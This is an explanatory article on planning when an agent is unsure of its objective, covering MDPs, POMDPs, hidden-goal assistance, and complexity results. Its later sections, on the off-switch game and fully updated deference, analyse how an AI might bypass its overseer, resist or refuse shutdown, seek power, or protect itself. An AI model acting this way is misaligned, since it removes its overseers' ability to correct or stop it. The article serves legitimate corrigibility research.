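# The computational cost of planning under uncertainty about the objective

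## The planning problem, its terms and a worked example

Planning under uncertainty about the objective means choosing actions well without knowing exactly what they should achieve. A household robot, for example, may know perfectly how kettles and doors work but not whether its owner wants tea or coffee. The problem belongs to decision theory and artificial intelligence, and it arises whenever a machine has to infer the wishes of the person it acts for. The agent can consider every plausible objective, weigh each by its probability, and plan with the expectation of learning more, or it can settle on one estimate and plan as if it were true. The first approach can achieve much better results, mainly because it gives the agent a reason to ask before it acts, but it can also take vastly more computation.

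### Planning with a known reward

The standard model of planning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). Given the current state and action, the earlier history doesn't help predict what happens next (the Markov property). The agent observes the state at every step, so it may be uncertain about the effects of its actions but not about its current state.

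A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the discounted sum of rewards equals the expected undiscounted total when the process has a probability 1 − γ of stopping at each step. With γ = 0.95, a reward one step away is worth 95% of the same reward now, as if the task had a 5% chance of ending first.

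The value V(s) of a state is the highest expected return available from it, and it satisfies an equation that refers back to itself:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. An algorithm known as value iteration starts from a guess at V, computes the right-hand side for every state, puts the results in place of the guess, and repeats until the numbers stop moving. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, give the price of one such sweep as on the order of |S|² × |A| operations, and for a fixed discount factor the number of sweeps also stays within a polynomial bound. That is cheap relative to the number of states, though the number of states may itself be enormous. Each yes-or-no feature of the world doubles it, and twenty features already make more than a million states.

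### Planning when the reward is the unknown

When the objective is uncertain, the reward function depends on a reward parameter θ that the agent cannot see, so R(s, a) becomes R(s, a; θ). θ could be the dish a user wants to cook, or a list of weights on speed, comfort and price. When θ names a task, it can also be called a goal. The agent's belief b(θ) is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ.

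What the user does or answers is evidence about θ, but only to an agent that has some idea how people with different goals behave. That idea is the user model, P(o | s, θ): the probability of seeing behaviour o in state s from a user whose goal is θ. It serves as the likelihood in Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) = P(o | s, θ) b(θ) / Σ P(o | s, θ′) b(θ′)

with the sum over all candidate goals θ′. Suppose the robot gives tea a probability of 0.6 and coffee 0.4, and its user model has tea drinkers walking to the left-hand cupboard 80% of the time and coffee drinkers 30% of the time. The user walks left. Tea now has weight 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and coffee 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and dividing each by their sum gives tea a probability of 0.8. Had both kinds of user been equally likely to walk left, the belief would have stayed at 0.6. And if the 80% and 30% are the wrong way round, the same arithmetic makes the robot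 steadily more confident of the wrong drink.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) formalizes this situation as a hidden-goal MDP. A user picks a goal from a finite list and works towards it. The assistant sees the state of the world and every action the user takes, but not the goal. The user model is the user's policy, which maps a state and a goal to a distribution over actions and need not be optimal. One can think of the hidden-goal MDP as a set of ordinary MDPs, one per goal, that share the same states. In each episode the assistant faces one of them without being told which. If it knew the goal, it would only have to solve an ordinary MDP.

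### Why the belief can serve as a state

The hidden-goal MDP is a special case of the partially observable MDP, or POMDP, which operations researchers and control theorists have studied since the 1960s. A POMDP adds to the MDP a set of observations and a function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. Any part of the state may be hidden, and the hidden part may move. The belief update therefore has more to do:

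b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum over old states s updates the belief to account for the action, and the factor O then reweights each new state by how likely the agent's observation is in that state. A robot that is lost in a corridor needs both operations because its position changes as it moves. If a goal stays fixed throughout the episode, the sum over possible old goals reduces to a single term, which leaves the simpler rule above.

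An agent that cannot see the full state can act well without remembering its whole history, provided it computes its belief correctly. Such a belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that no further detail about past actions and observations would improve any prediction. Two histories that end in the same belief therefore call for the same action. This lets Kaelbling and colleagues recast the POMDP as a fully observed MDP whose states are beliefs. The actions stay the same, and the reward for action a under belief b is the average Σ b(s) R(s, a). They concede that this looks odd, since the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing that things are going well. They answer that a belief computed from a correct model gives the true frequencies of the hidden states, so the average is the reward the agent should expect, but if the model is wrong, the average may be wrong too.

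A policy that solves this belief MDP is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it has the highest expected return under the belief, taking into account what the agent will learn along the way. Information-gathering actions need no special category. Asking a question is valuable because it changes the belief to one that lets the agent act better. This is also why Kaelbling and colleagues reject the most probable state as a general substitute for the belief. Two robots may have the same best guess about their location, but one that is almost sure should walk on, while one that is lost should ask for directions.

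After this recasting, no algorithm can go through the beliefs one at a time, as value iteration does with states, because beliefs form a continuum. The formulation so far also assumes that the user follows a fixed policy. If the user plans too, knowing that the assistant is watching and learning, the problem becomes a two-player game called the assistance game.

### Three kinds of cost

"Expensive" can mean three things here. Computing a plan takes processor time and memory. Gathering data takes questions, observations and the user's patience. Updating the belief also takes computation, at every step while the agent is running, whether or not the agent plans well with the result.

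Fern and colleagues distinguish the first two when they list the obstacles to building an assistant. At the start, the assistant lacks accurate information about how its user behaves and which goals are common, and faster processors can't supply that missing data. Even with a perfect model, it would still have to solve the hidden-goal MDP. Updating is also demanding, since thirty independent yes-or-no preferences give θ more than a billion possible values, and the rule above requires a multiplication for each one after every observation. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller found that this is a barrier in itself, because computing a full belief, or even writing it down, is intractable for large problems.

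Complexity theory classifies planning problems by how the computation needed to solve them grows with the length of their descriptions.

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by some fixed power of that length.
- NP contains those solvable, in the words of Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, by "guessing the answer and checking it in polynomial time".
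- PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation runs. It includes all of NP, since a machine can try the guesses one after another and reuse the same memory.
- NEXP is the counterpart of NP with exponential time allowed for the checking, and it includes all of PSPACE.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PSPACE-complete problem would therefore give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PSPACE.

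Theorists have proved that P differs from NEXP, but whether it differs from NP, or even from PSPACE, remains open. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes the P versus NP question intuitively as whether everything efficiently verifiable is also efficiently computable. Aaronson (2026) noted in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* that the several hundred machine-written mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026 did not settle it. Later that month, an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3SAT, a standard NP-complete puzzle about satisfying logical clauses, needs time exponential in its number of variables n. According to Aaronson, the new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps, which for a thousand variables, ignoring constants, is still about 10¹⁶⁵. The usual remark that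 PSPACE-complete problems need exponential time is therefore a belief, and it is safer to say that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for them and few expect one.

These classes matter here because hiding part of the state appears to move planning from one to another. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed that fully observed MDPs are in P, while the partially observed version is PSPACE-complete. Establishing whether hiding only the goal has this effect requires a separate proof. Such results also describe the worst case. Boutilier and colleagues interpret them as showing how badly any algorithm can perform on an "arbitrarily unfortunate" instance, and find it more interesting to ask which methods do well on the instances that come up in practice.

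### A user who wants A or B

For example, suppose a user wants either A or B, and the assistant's belief assigns probability 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. The assistant can choose among five actions, and the discount factor is 0.95.

| Action | Reward if the user wants A | Reward if the user wants B | Expected immediate reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve A | +10 | −10 | 2 | The task ends |
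| Serve B | −10 | +10 | −2 | The task ends |
| Compromise | +3 | +3 | 3 | The task ends |
| Ask | −1 | −1 | −1 | The assistant learns the goal |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | The assistant learns nothing |

In this simple user model, a user who wants A always answers "A" and a user who wants B always answers "B", so one question moves the belief to 0 or 1. Both kinds of user behave the same way while the assistant waits, so waiting leaves the belief at 0.6.

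The solution comes from working backwards. Once the assistant knows the goal, it serves the right thing and earns 10, whichever goal it turned out to be. That reward arrives one step after the question, so asking and then serving is worth

−1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5

The compromise is the best of the actions that end the task at once, with a value of 3. Waiting a turn before asking gives 0.95 × 8.5, or about 8.1, and each further turn of delay reduces the value by another 5%. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore to ask and then serve, with a value of 8.5.

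The value of information is the amount by which an observation raises the expected reward of the best later decision, before subtracting any reward lost by making the observation. Leaving discounting aside, the assistant can expect 10 with the answer and at most 3 without it, so the answer is worth 10 − 3 = 7. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* shows that different ways of measuring this quantity can rank the same sources of information differently for a risk-averse decision-maker, but they agree for one that maximises an expected sum, as here. Asking the question reduces the reward by 1 and the one-step delay reduces it by 0.5 (5% of 10), which leaves a net gain of 5.5 over the compromise. An assistant that knew the goal from the start would earn 10, so the best policy has a regret of 1.5.

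The right action depends on the belief. If p is the probability of A, serving A immediately is worth 20p − 10. This exceeds the value of the compromise when p is above 0.65, but exceeds the value of asking only when p is above 0.925. The same holds for B by symmetry, so the assistant should ask when p is between 0.075 and 0.925. A is the more probable goal at both p = 0.6 and p = 0.95, but the assistant should ask at 0.6 and serve A at 0.95.

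Kaelbling and colleagues use a similar problem, in which an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the other and −1 for listening. Listening is right only 85% of the time, so the agent should keep listening until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. When they cut the accuracy to 65%, the required margin rose to five, and the agent had to keep track of many more situations. In the A-or-B problem the user is truthful, so the assistant doesn't need to repeat its question or track these situations, and the problem is small enough to solve by hand. The sections below apply each approximate planner to this version, with 8.5 as the value to match.

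## When one average reward function is enough, and when it is not

Most of the value in the A-or-B problem came from being able to ask the user a question. If the assistant could not ask and had no other way to learn what the user wanted, it could average the candidate reward functions once, weighting each by its probability, and solve an ordinary MDP with the result instead of planning with its belief. This shortcut is exact in every MDP with an uncertain reward, however many goals there are, provided the agent will learn nothing more about θ and maximizes expected return.

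### Why averaging works

Fix any policy π, and let w(s, a) be the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting as γᵗ. The return of π under a particular θ is a weighted sum of rewards:

V(π; θ) = Σ w(s, a) R(s, a; θ)

The weights depend on the policy and on the transition probabilities. Neither involves θ, because an agent that learns nothing about the goal behaves the same way whatever the goal is. Averaging over the belief therefore leaves the weights alone and changes only the rewards:

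Σ b(θ) V(π; θ) = Σ w(s, a) R̄(s, a), where R̄(s, a) = Σ b(θ) R(s, a; θ)

R̄ is the mean reward function. The equation holds for every policy, so the policy with the highest expected return under the belief is also the optimal policy for R̄.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for an agent that watches an expert, infers a distribution over the reward functions the expert might have, and must then act for itself. They wanted the policy that loses least, on average, compared with the best policy for the true reward. Minimising that loss directly looked difficult, and the theorem let them solve one MDP instead. (They state it for every norm of the losses across states, though linearity only secures it for the plain sum.)

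With K candidate goals, forming R̄ takes about K × |S| × |A| multiplications, and planning then takes no more computation than it would with a known reward. Obtaining the belief still takes a lot of computation. Ramachandran and Amir could not derive the posterior mean analytically even from a uniform prior, so they estimated it by sampling, with a random walk through the space of reward functions. The walk keeps the current optimal policy and updates it when the reward changes, so it doesn't have to solve a new MDP from scratch at each step. For a uniform prior, and rewards scaled down in proportion to the number of states N, they proved that the walk comes within ε of the correct distribution in O(N² log 1/ε) steps.

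*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) extends the theorem to assistance games that have a learning phase followed by a deployment phase. In deployment the robot works alone and no longer observes the human, so it should maximise reward for the mean θ. In the paper's example, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ represents the human's preference and can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each.

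Suppose the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3, one of each in the middle third, and two paperclips above that. The robot starts with a uniform belief and sees two staples, so its belief is now uniform on [0, 1/3), with a mean of 1/6. At that mean, its options are worth:

- 90 staples: 90 × 5/6 = 75
- 50 of each: 50 × 1/6 + 50 × 5/6 = 50
- 90 paperclips: 90 × 1/6 = 15

The robot makes 90 staples. It would do the same if it knew θ exactly, because 90 staples are worth more than 50 of each for every θ below 4/9, so its remaining uncertainty is harmless. If the human had made one of each, the mean of θ would be 1/2 and the three options would be worth 45, 50 and 45. The robot would then make 50 of each, but a robot that knew θ would sometimes choose differently and earn about 53.3 on average. The mean reward function gives the best policy for an agent that doesn't know θ, but that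 policy can earn less than the policy of an agent that does.

Averaging θ gives the same result here as averaging the reward functions, because the reward is linear in θ. When the reward isn't linear in θ, the theorem applies to the average of the reward functions, not to the reward function at the average θ. In the A-or-B problem, serving A is worth 2 and serving B is worth −2 under the mean reward function. No user has this reward function, and there is no goal halfway between A and B, but the mean is still the right function to optimise if the assistant can't find out more about the user's goal.

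### The mean and the most probable estimate

"Planning with a single reward function" can also mean using the most probable one rather than the average, and the two methods choose different actions in the A-or-B problem.

| Planner | Reward for serving A, as the planner sees it | First action | True expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable estimate | 10 | Serve A | 2 |
| Mean reward function | 2 | Compromise | 3 |
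| Bayes-optimal policy | 2 now, 10 if the user confirms A | Ask | 8.5 |

The planner that uses the most probable reward function ignores the 40% chance that serving A loses 10 points, while the planner that uses the mean reward function accounts for it and compromises. Neither asks a question, because under any fixed reward function asking loses 1 point and the answer changes nothing. The worst planner in the table scores 6.5 points below the best, with 1 point due to the choice of estimate and 5.5 to the failure to ask. The two estimates lead to the same choice again once the probability of A passes 0.65.

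Researchers have disagreed about which estimate is better in practice. Ramachandran and Amir favour the mean because a posterior over rewards typically has several peaks, and the highest one may represent the rest badly. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the most probable estimate with the example of a chain of five states. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other jumps back to the left end. The learner sees an expert always try to move right, knows the three middle rewards, and has to infer the two at the ends. The most probable reward function reproduces the expert's policy. Under the posterior mean, jumping back looks best in the leftmost state, although the expert never does it, because the mean averages in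 many reward functions that do not fit what the expert did.

In larger gridworlds with the correct prior, Choi and Kim's estimate lost less value than the posterior mean in all four settings where they could run both, in one case 0.16 against 2.21. With a uniform prior, it lost less in three of the four. These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees the best average return only to an agent whose belief is right. The likelihood in these tests assumed an expert who makes occasional mistakes, but the actual expert made none, so the posterior left too much weight on rewards that the behaviour had ruled out. The posterior mean also came from a finite run of sampling, which adds error if it stops too early. An agent should plan with the average reward function if it can trust its belief, but the most probable estimate may happen to be more robust if its user model is poor.

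### Where the theorem stops applying

The proof needs weights w(s, a) that do not vary with θ, but they vary once the agent can learn about θ. Under the policy "ask, then serve what the user names", the assistant serves A exactly when the user wants A, so after the question it is certain to earn 10. A planner that averaged the behaviour and the rewards separately would calculate a 60% chance of an action worth 2 and a 40% chance of one worth −2, for a total of 0.4. The difference of 9.6 comes entirely from the match between action and goal, which the average reward function does not capture. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) likewise points out that the textbook advice to replace an uncertain reward with its expectation assumes that the agent cannot learn more about its reward.

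The theorem can fail for a risk-averse assistant even when there is nothing to learn. If the compromise gave a reward of 1 instead of 3, serving A would be the best choice under the mean reward function, with an average of 2, but such an assistant might choose the certain 1 to avoid a 40% chance of losing 10.

The weights also vary with θ when other people adapt to what the agent will conclude. In the office-supplies example, suppose the human makes only the item she values more. At θ = 0.49 she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her, and the robot then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she made one of each instead, she would give up 0.02, but the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50. In total, two staples lead to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), and one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues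 found when they computed the optimal pair of policies. Once she has left and the robot works alone, planning with the mean is again optimal. It isn't enough during the learning phase, because her actions depend on how the robot will interpret them, so the two policies have to be computed together.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this in a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward parameters. The robot's regret was lower when simulated humans chose demonstrations based on what the robot would infer from them than when they just collected the most reward.

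### When the user will reveal the goal anyway

Sometimes an agent will receive information about its objective whatever it does. This case falls between an agent that learns nothing and one that must decide what to ask, and it still takes little computation to solve. The coming information can change what the agent should do now. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) compares agents that will receive one observation with agents that will receive two, and measures how much longer the prospect of a second observation makes them wait before committing to a reward.

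*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies the extreme version, in which the human announces the entire reward function at some time t. The agent learns nothing about it before then and cannot affect the timing. The paper calls this a delayed-specification game. In one of its examples, a driver without a passenger doesn't know the next destination but can wait near many likely passengers.

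After the announcement the agent faces an ordinary MDP, so the only open question is how to behave until then. Let V̄(s) be the average over goals of the best return available from state s to an agent that knows the goal. The agent should choose its early actions to maximise the expected value of

R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R̄(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗ V̄(sₜ)

The mean reward function still applies to the steps before the announcement. When the announcement comes, the agent should be in a state from which it can serve many goals well. Turner and colleagues call a rescaled version of V̄ the agent's power. V̄(s) is never lower than the best return under the mean reward function, since an informed agent can always copy an uninformed one. In the A-or-B problem this difference is 7, which is the value of information.

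If the announcement is postponed indefinitely, the power term shrinks toward zero and the agent can't do better than maximise the mean reward. If every state has the same mean reward, only the power term distinguishes one policy from another, so the agent spends the time before the announcement keeping its options open.

When the announcement has a fixed probability p of arriving at each step, Turner and colleagues prove that the agent can find the optimal policy before it arrives by solving an ordinary MDP with reward (1 − p) R̄(s) + p V̄(s) and discount factor (1 − p)γ. With K candidate goals, the agent solves K ordinary MDPs to obtain V̄ and one more to plan. If the date of the announcement is known, the same approach works with a fixed-length plan that has V̄ as its final payoff.

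Turner and colleagues contrast this with solving POMDPs in general, which is PSPACE-hard, but they do not prove any hardness for the delayed games. The delayed games avoid the difficulty of general POMDPs because the agent only ever has one of two kinds of belief, the prior or certainty, and no action moves it from one to the other. An agent that chose among questions with partial answers would have to plan for all the beliefs between the prior and certainty.

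Suppose the A-or-B assistant can't ask, but the user announces the goal with probability p each turn. Waiting for the announcement and then serving is worth 9.5p / (0.05 + 0.95p). This exceeds the value of the compromise once p is above about 0.023, so waiting is better even when the chance of an announcement is only one in forty per turn. If the assistant can also ask, it should ask rather than wait unless p is above about 0.30. A planner that uses only the mean reward function compromises at once in all these cases.

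Computing V̄ exactly requires a list of goals and their probabilities, which designers may not have. Turner and colleagues therefore tested attainable utility preservation, a rough heuristic for keeping options open that penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue randomly chosen goals. They scored it in two small gridworlds as if the true goal arrived at step 10. Over 1,000 random goals, an agent using it beat an ordinary agent 780 times in one world but only 493 times in the other, where the median difference was about zero. Nobody has derived the heuristic as a solution to the game.

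The model also assumes that the announcement will come whatever the agent does. Turner and colleagues point out that, outside the model, an agent trying to preserve its power might stop people from correcting it.

### What a point estimate does to deference

An off switch is a source of information that the agent may be able to block. Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that, under fairly broad conditions, most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. A planner with one fixed reward function will therefore often have a reason to resist being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the off-switch game to find out whether uncertainty about the reward removes that reason.

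A robot doesn't know how much an action is worth to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and defer to the human, who either allows it or switches the robot off. Say the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once earns 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the human knows the value and always decides correctly, deferring earns 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because she stops every harmful action. The gain of 4 is again a value of information. With such a human, the robot can't lose by deferring, whatever it believes about the action's value, and it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

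Now let the human make the wrong decision with probability ε. She allows a good action with probability 1 − ε and a harmful one with probability ε, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10(1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10ε = 6 − 10ε

This beats acting at once while ε is below 0.4. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give the general formula for any belief and any pattern of errors:

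value of deferring = p₊ r₊ e₊ + p₋ (1 − r₋) e₋

Here p₊ is the probability that the action is good, e₊ is its average value when it is good, and r₊ is the probability that the human then decides correctly. The symbols with a minus sign are the same quantities for a harmful action, so e₋ is negative. (The printed theorem has r₋ where it should have 1 − r₋, but the last line of its proof has the right term.) The formula accounts separately for vetoing a good action and approving a harmful one. In the example, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting, if the overseer approves everything, and 0 if the overseer vetoes everything.

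If the robot replaces its belief with the mean, it becomes certain that the action is worth 2. It calculates that acting still earns 2 but deferring now earns 2(1 − ε), so it gains nothing from a perfect overseer and prefers to bypass an imperfect one, however small ε is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that deferring is optimal for a robot that is certain of the reward only if the human is perfectly rational. Using the mean was exact for an agent with nothing to learn, but here it removes the robot's whole reason to listen to the human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, with a human of bounded rationality, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its switch alone. It isn't sufficient, as the threshold of 0.4 shows.

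More uncertainty does not always help either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who deliberately makes the robot less sure of the objective than its evidence warrants. The robot then defers more readily but proposes worse actions. It is most valuable to the customer when its uncertainty matches the true posterior, and exaggerating that uncertainty reduces its value more steeply when there are more actions to choose from. The researchers also describe a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The goal is clear and the passenger's judgement is poor, so giving the passenger an off switch would be a mistake.

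The game has a single round, and there is no penalty for asking the human. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes both assumptions. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that this action is bad, but it stays on because it can propose the other one in the remaining 99 rounds. It would shut down if the human could also answer "wait", because "shut down" would then mean that no available action is worth taking. If there is a penalty each time the robot asks, it will sometimes act without asking. Freedman and Gleave regard that as acceptable up to a point, because an assistant that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless.

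### The objection from fully updated deference

A robot that defers because it is uncertain should defer less as it learns. In the off-switch example, let q be the robot's current probability that the action is good. Acting has an expected value of 20q − 10 and deferring has an expected value of 10q − 10ε, so the robot defers only while q is between ε and 1 − ε. Below ε it switches itself off, and above 1 − ε it acts without asking. If the overseer is right 90% of the time, the robot stops deferring to her once it is more than 90% sure the action is good, because it then trusts its own judgement more than hers.

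If the robot's confidence is justified, that is the best policy for the human. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that the confidence may be unjustified, and that the off switch matters most when it is. A capable agent would also plan more than one round ahead. It could refuse to shut down, study people until it had learned all it could from them, and then pursue whatever objective its learning rule had arrived at. Uncertainty would give it a reason to observe humans but no lasting reason to obey them. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

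In an exchange in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, agrees that an agent with no prospect of further information could maximise the mean utility. But more information is generally available, he writes, so the agent will act cautiously, observe and ask permission. It could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had given every better one a prior probability of zero. If the prior excludes the true objective but includes one that secures 99.9% of its value, people would probably still do far better than they would unaided.

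Yudkowsky replied that the agent will stop exploring, even if it is still uncertain, once gathering more evidence would lose more value than it gains. From then on it maximises the mean of the reward functions it still considers possible. The theorem from the start of the section then applies, because the agent has nothing left worth learning. He expects that for any learning rule anyone can currently write down, that mean will lie "far away from true human values". He also argues that an agent that foresees this point has a reason to protect itself beforehand.

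Astral Codex Ten traces the disagreement to whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence would correct. The algebra supports that reading, because the rule "defer while q is below 1 − ε" depends on the accuracy of q, which comes from a prior and a user model. The robot in the first section, whose user model had the two cupboards the wrong way round, would cross the threshold confident in the wrong drink. In a similar example from the discussion under *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream attributes their request for chocolate to a bias against admitting a plain taste. Widening the prior and allowing for several user models reduce this danger, but they also enlarge the belief the agent has to compute with.

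In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that errors in the prior or the parameterised reward function can remove a system's incentive to obey its off switch. A designer wants the switch to work even if some of the system's code is wrong. According to MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, Carey would prefer obedience to shutdown commands to depend on something much smaller, such as a single human-verified module. Simple ways of adding such a guarantee to a value-learning agent have their own problems.

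## Why exact planning with a hidden goal is hard

An assistant that can still learn what its user wants has to plan with its whole belief, and the number of situations it must plan for multiplies with every step it looks ahead. If each step ends in one of two observations, a thirty-step plan has to cover more than a billion histories. This growth alone doesn't prove the problem hard, because a shortcut might make most of those histories irrelevant, as averaging the reward functions does when the assistant has nothing to learn. But complexity theorists have shown that there is probably no general shortcut, and their proofs also show which features of a problem make it hard.

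### What is known about POMDPs in general

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* shows that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a POMDP with all its states listed has a policy whose expected total reward over a limited number of steps is at least a target r. A computer can decide this with modest memory by working through the tree of actions and observations one branch at a time and reusing the same space for each branch, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of steps.

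Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) restate the hardness proof in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*. At the start, a random draw selects one clause of a logical formula, and the agent never sees which. The clause stays the same throughout, much as a user's goal does, so the result also applies to a goal that never changes, as a proof below confirms.

No algorithm can answer the exact question when the agent acts forever. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credit this result to Madani, Hanks and Condon, who adapted a known fact about probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton reads a string of letters and moves at random between its states after each letter. No algorithm can tell, for every automaton, whether some string takes it to an accepting state with a probability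 above a given threshold. An agent that observes nothing faces the same problem, with its actions as the letters and its plan as the string.

Discounting makes this problem much less serious in practice. With γ = 0.95 and rewards of at most 10, everything after step 200 adds less than 0.01 to the return, so a planner can ignore it and solve a finite problem. Only the exact comparison with a threshold is impossible. Without discounting, the same argument shows that approximation is impossible too.

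The argument also requires a hidden state that keeps changing, so it doesn't apply to a fixed goal. Work on a closely related model suggests that a fixed hidden state is easier to handle. In this model, an MDP has a finite list of possible sets of transition probabilities, one of which holds throughout. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024) considers conditions on which states the process visits infinitely often. It shows that deciding whether some policy meets such a condition with probability 1, whichever set holds, is PSPACE-complete. The same question is undecidable for POMDPs in general. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) treats a similar family of conditions and gives an algorithm that approximates the best achievable probability of success, though its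 memory use can grow doubly exponentially.

In both papers, a policy must succeed under the least favourable possibility, whereas an agent with a belief cares about the average over possibilities, weighted by that belief. The two requirements are the same when the policy must succeed with probability 1, because if it can fail under even one possibility with positive weight, its average probability of success is below 1. Neither paper settles whether an algorithm can exactly compare discounted returns when only the goal is hidden.

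Lusena and colleagues proved that finding a plan close to the best is also hard in general. Unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the best value of every POMDP with non-negative rewards to within any fixed percentage below 100%. Guaranteeing an error below a fixed number of reward points is no easier. For example, if an algorithm is accurate to within 5 points, multiplying all rewards by 1,000 before running it and dividing its answer by 1,000 reduces the error to at most 0.005.

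Lusena and colleagues' proof starts from formulas that an agent can satisfy either almost always or almost never. The agent sets the variables and then has to repeat their values as the process goes through the formula clause by clause. Because the agent could misreport a value, a hidden part of the state stores the value of one variable, and a mismatch ends all further reward. A single check misses most false reports, so the proof chains many rounds together and draws a new variable to check in each. If the stored variable stayed the same throughout, as a user's goal does, an agent that misreported x₃ without being caught could safely do so again in every later round. The proof therefore doesn't extend, as it stands, to a goal that never changes.

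Planning with a hidden goal is easier when the number of candidate goals is fixed than when it grows with the problem. An older result, which Lusena and colleagues attribute to Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko, covers POMDPs whose reward is the probability of reaching a target and in which only a fixed number of hidden states can produce the same observation. For these, an algorithm can approximate the best policy to within a constant error. In a hidden-goal MDP, the assistant sees everything except the goal, so the number of states behind each observation is the number of goals. Chatterjee and colleagues similarly find that deciding whether success can come arbitrarily close to certain is in P when the number of possibilities is fixed.

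### From a logical formula to an assistant

Fern and colleagues proved that hidden-goal MDPs are PSPACE-complete over a limited number of steps, even if every action has a predictable effect. Membership in PSPACE is immediate, since a hidden-goal MDP is a POMDP. For hardness, they show how to turn any quantified Boolean formula into an assistance problem, so that an algorithm for the assistance problem would also decide whether the formula is true. A small example of such a formula is

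∀x₁ ∃x₂ : (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂)

The formula means that for every value of x₁, some value of x₂ makes both clauses true. The first clause is true when at least one variable is 1, and the second is true when at least one is 0. The formula is true because x₂ can always take the opposite value to x₁. Deciding whether longer formulas are true, when "for all" and "exists" alternate many times, is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

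The translation works as follows.

1. Each clause becomes a possible goal. The user picks one at random, with equal probabilities, and keeps it secret.
2. The visible state consists of the number of the next variable and a flag that is on if the user's clause is already true.
3. The user sets each "for all" variable by flipping a fair coin.
4. The assistant sets each "exists" variable.
5. At the end, the assistant earns 1 if the user's clause is true and 0 if it is false.

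In the example there are two equally likely goals, the user flips a coin for x₁, and the assistant then chooses x₂.

| x₁ (user) | x₂ (assistant) | Reward if the goal is x₁ ∨ x₂ | Reward if the goal is ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

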